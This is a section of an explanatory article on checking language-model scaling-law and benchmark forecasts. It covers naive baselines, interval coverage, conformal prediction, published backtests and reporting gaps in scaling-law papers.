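### Compare with a naive baseline

A small error may only mean that the target was easy to predict. For loss, a simple baseline is the best result so far, on the assumption that the larger model will do no better. For a trend over time, it could be the latest record plus the average past gain. The comparison fits in one number:

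skill = 1 - (forecast's average error)/(baseline's average error)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the baseline, and negative for one that is worse.

Choshen's team tested the best-result-so-far baseline and a similar one on their collection of model families. These baselines had an average error of 18%, while good scaling laws got down to about 4%, which is a skill of nearly 0.8. But the baseline gets harder to beat as a curve flattens. In the five-scale example, the loss at x = 4 differs from the loss at x = 7 by only 3%, while the straight line's prediction is off by about ten times as much. A forecast that can't beat the baseline adds nothing to what people already know, however well its curve fits past results.

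Choshen's team chose 4% as a standard partly because they found no widely adopted change in model design with an effect smaller than 4%, and partly because reported differences between seeds reach 3.5%, though controlled runs of language models have shown much less seed noise. An error small enough for choosing between designs can still be far too large for planning a frontier run. At 10^24 FLOP, the Chinchilla equation implies that reducing the loss by 4% takes about 16 times as much compute.

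### Count how often the intervals contain the results

If a forecaster publishes 90% intervals, about 90% of later results should fall inside them. Checking this takes more held-out results than most studies have. Intervals that cover only 70% of results will still contain all of three results about a third of the time, at least nine of ten 15% of the time, and at least 18 of 20 only 4% of the time. These figures assume independent results, so several models from one family provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

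Judging forecasts by coverage alone rewards intervals that are too wide to be useful. A standard score for 90% intervals avoids this by adding each interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The forecaster with the lowest average score does best. If the result is 81%, an interval from 80% to 90% scores 10, which is its width. An interval from 84% to 90% scores 66, which is its width of 6 plus a penalty of 60 for missing by 3 points.

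Many studies bootstrap their intervals. Bryant and Liu warn against this for predicting a new run, because the bootstrap measures how much the fitted curve would vary but ignores the noise in the new run and any error in the equation. They instead use conformal prediction, which builds the interval from past forecast errors.

They sort the runs by compute, fit the curve to the lowest 40%, and predict every run above that cut. For each one they record ln(predicted loss) - ln(observed loss). Then they move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, until it reaches 85%. For a 90% interval they set aside the most extreme 5% of errors at each end. If the remaining errors run from q_low to q_high, the interval goes from

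predicted loss × e^(-q_high) to predicted loss × e^(-q_low)

Suppose the predicted loss is 2.00 and the errors run from -0.01 to +0.03. The interval is then 1.94 to 2.02. It extends further below the prediction than above it because past predictions were more often too high.

The method requires exchangeability, which means that the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the recorded ones. If that holds, a 90% interval contains the new result at least 90% of the time, even if the noise isn't normally distributed or the equation is wrong.

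Extrapolation makes this assumption less plausible. Bryant and Liu sort the runs by compute, so they at least record the relevant kind of error, from predicting larger models. But if the target is further from the fitted data than any run in the backtests was, the forecast's error will probably be larger than the recorded ones.

Many of the errors also come from the same runs. A hundred runs produce 375 errors, but only 60 different runs contribute to them, and the 15 largest runs account for 40%. An unlucky result in one of those 15 is therefore counted ten times. The formula also needs at least 19 errors to give a 90% interval with 5% in each tail, so a fit to a handful of frontier models can't provide one.

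A conformal interval can partly correct the forecast from a wrong curve. In the five-scale example, fitting the straight line to the first two, three or four scales and predicting each larger one gives six predictions, all too low by between 0.08 and 0.39 in ln L. An interval built from errors like these would sit above the line's forecast, closer to the true value. But when every error has the same sign, it is better to replace the curve.

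### Report every curve that passes

More than one equation will often pass these tests. The forecaster should publish the central value and interval from each equation that passes rather than an average, which may match none of their predictions.

A laboratory can also use the full range of predictions to decide what to do next. If all the surviving curves put the model below a safety threshold, the choice between them matters less, although they may all have missed the same bend. If some put it above, the laboratory can prepare for the higher result, or train an intermediate model at a scale where the predictions differ by more than the noise.

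### How earlier benchmark forecasts did

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) is an early backtest of this kind. It covered 36 models with 11 architectures, spanning five powers of ten in compute. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and amount of training text, then fitted S-shaped curves relating loss to scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. He held out the models with the lowest loss and predicted their scores from the rest.

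When forecasts were extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error for whole benchmarks was 6 percentage points, and it grew gradually with the distance extrapolated. Such forecasts are useful but not precise. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 6-point error would be half of the expected change.

Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, particularly those scored by multiple choice. The curves still predicted results significantly better than chance and than a simple baseline built from each task's average. Extrapolation also required data that already showed some progress, because a steep rise was hard to foresee from the results of weak models alone.

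Pimpale and colleagues backtested forecasts on 38 models with results on six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date, divided them into four groups of about equal size, and predicted each group after the first from all the groups before it. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, in forecasts from compute, no smaller one) had beaten.

The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for six methods. Some predict scores directly. Others first predict a general measure of ability, either a weighted average of benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers.

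| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Weighted average of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose release date and Elo for their real forecasts because almost all public frontier models had Elo ratings. In early 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 agents with a simple scaffold would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with the best scaffolds would solve 87%. (Their list of contributions gives 55% and 85%.) The forecast covered most of a year, but some of the backtests covered only two months, a limit they acknowledge.

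The higher forecast was about 4 to 6 points too high, within the typical backtest error. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the turn of the year. A forecast of no progress beyond the 62.2% scaffold would have been about 19 points too low. The lower forecast is harder to judge because checking it requires running the same simple scaffold with newer models.

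Flaws in the benchmark make even the near miss hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of about 500 in the benchmark. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model without prior knowledge of the tests could not score above about 84%.

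Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%, so part of their overestimate may come from the benchmark. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. The final score doesn't show how much each fault contributed, so a forecast can be close to the reported number without predicting the underlying ability equally well.

The same forecasters were much less certain about RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. Their best guess was that agents would match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is no help for many decisions, but giving only a single date would hide the uncertainty.

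### What published studies report

Most scaling-law papers omit much of this procedure. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 such papers and counted how many reported the details needed to reproduce the work.

| Detail | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definition of the equation's variables | 36 |
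| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Most of the 51 papers surveyed did not report any meaningful check of their scaling law. Most of the others extrapolated to larger models and checked whether the results followed the curve. The survey found no agreement on how far it is safe to extrapolate. Most of the papers that gave the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50 per law, and only 13 of the 51 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters.

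Li and colleagues refitted three datasets, changing one decision at a time, and every decision they tried affected the result. In one test they kept only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 10^22 FLOP the fitted optimum was below 18. When they kept only models trained on at least 22, the optimum was above 22. A forecaster should therefore be suspicious of an optimum that lies outside the tested range, or that changes whenever that range changes.

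Their checklist sets out what researchers should report: the equation and its assumptions, how they trained and measured the models, and how they fitted the constants. It includes an entry for validating the law, but its short version has no entries for replicates, a naive baseline or interval coverage. Researchers could complete it and still forecast badly, though readers would be able to find out why.

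Choshen's team collected results for 485 models and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws. They concluded that fitting a scaling law to five models is "a safe bet" and that using more makes the result steadier. The models can be small, but a single unusual one can spoil the forecast. This happened with a 2.8-billion-parameter model in the Pythia family, which cross-validation failed to identify.

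Five models can be enough for a central forecast of loss within one family, but not to check the variance or the coverage of an interval. Fitting an equation with five constants, such as Chinchilla's, to five final results leaves no residuals to examine. Choshen's team instead fitted many checkpoints from each run, which improved their forecasts, but checkpoints from the same run aren't independent of each other.

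### When there are too few frontier models

Some of these tests can't be run at the frontier because they need more data than it can supply. Nobody can measure the seed noise of frontier runs without repeating them, and too few models set records each year to establish how often a 90% interval contains the actual result.

A laboratory can also repeat its small runs, hold out the largest models in its own series, and register a forecast before the main run starts. It can then update the forecast during training, since Choshen's team found that the first third of a run was generally enough to estimate the final loss. Outsiders can fix a target in advance, hold out the latest releases, compare their forecast with a baseline, and publish every curve that passes. They can also test many benchmarks at once, although a new type of model may shift all the results together.

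A few correct forecasts are only weak evidence that a forecasting method is reliable. If a method has made ten independent forecasts and all were right, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). After a single success, such as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, that limit is 95%.

With so little data, a forecaster can justify a conditional statement that extrapolates no further than the backtests did, for example that a model with the same recipe and up to ten times the compute will probably score within about 10 points of the curve. The data can't show that the model has less than a 1% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold. Showing that with 95% confidence from past forecasts alone would take about 300 independent forecasts without a dangerous surprise.
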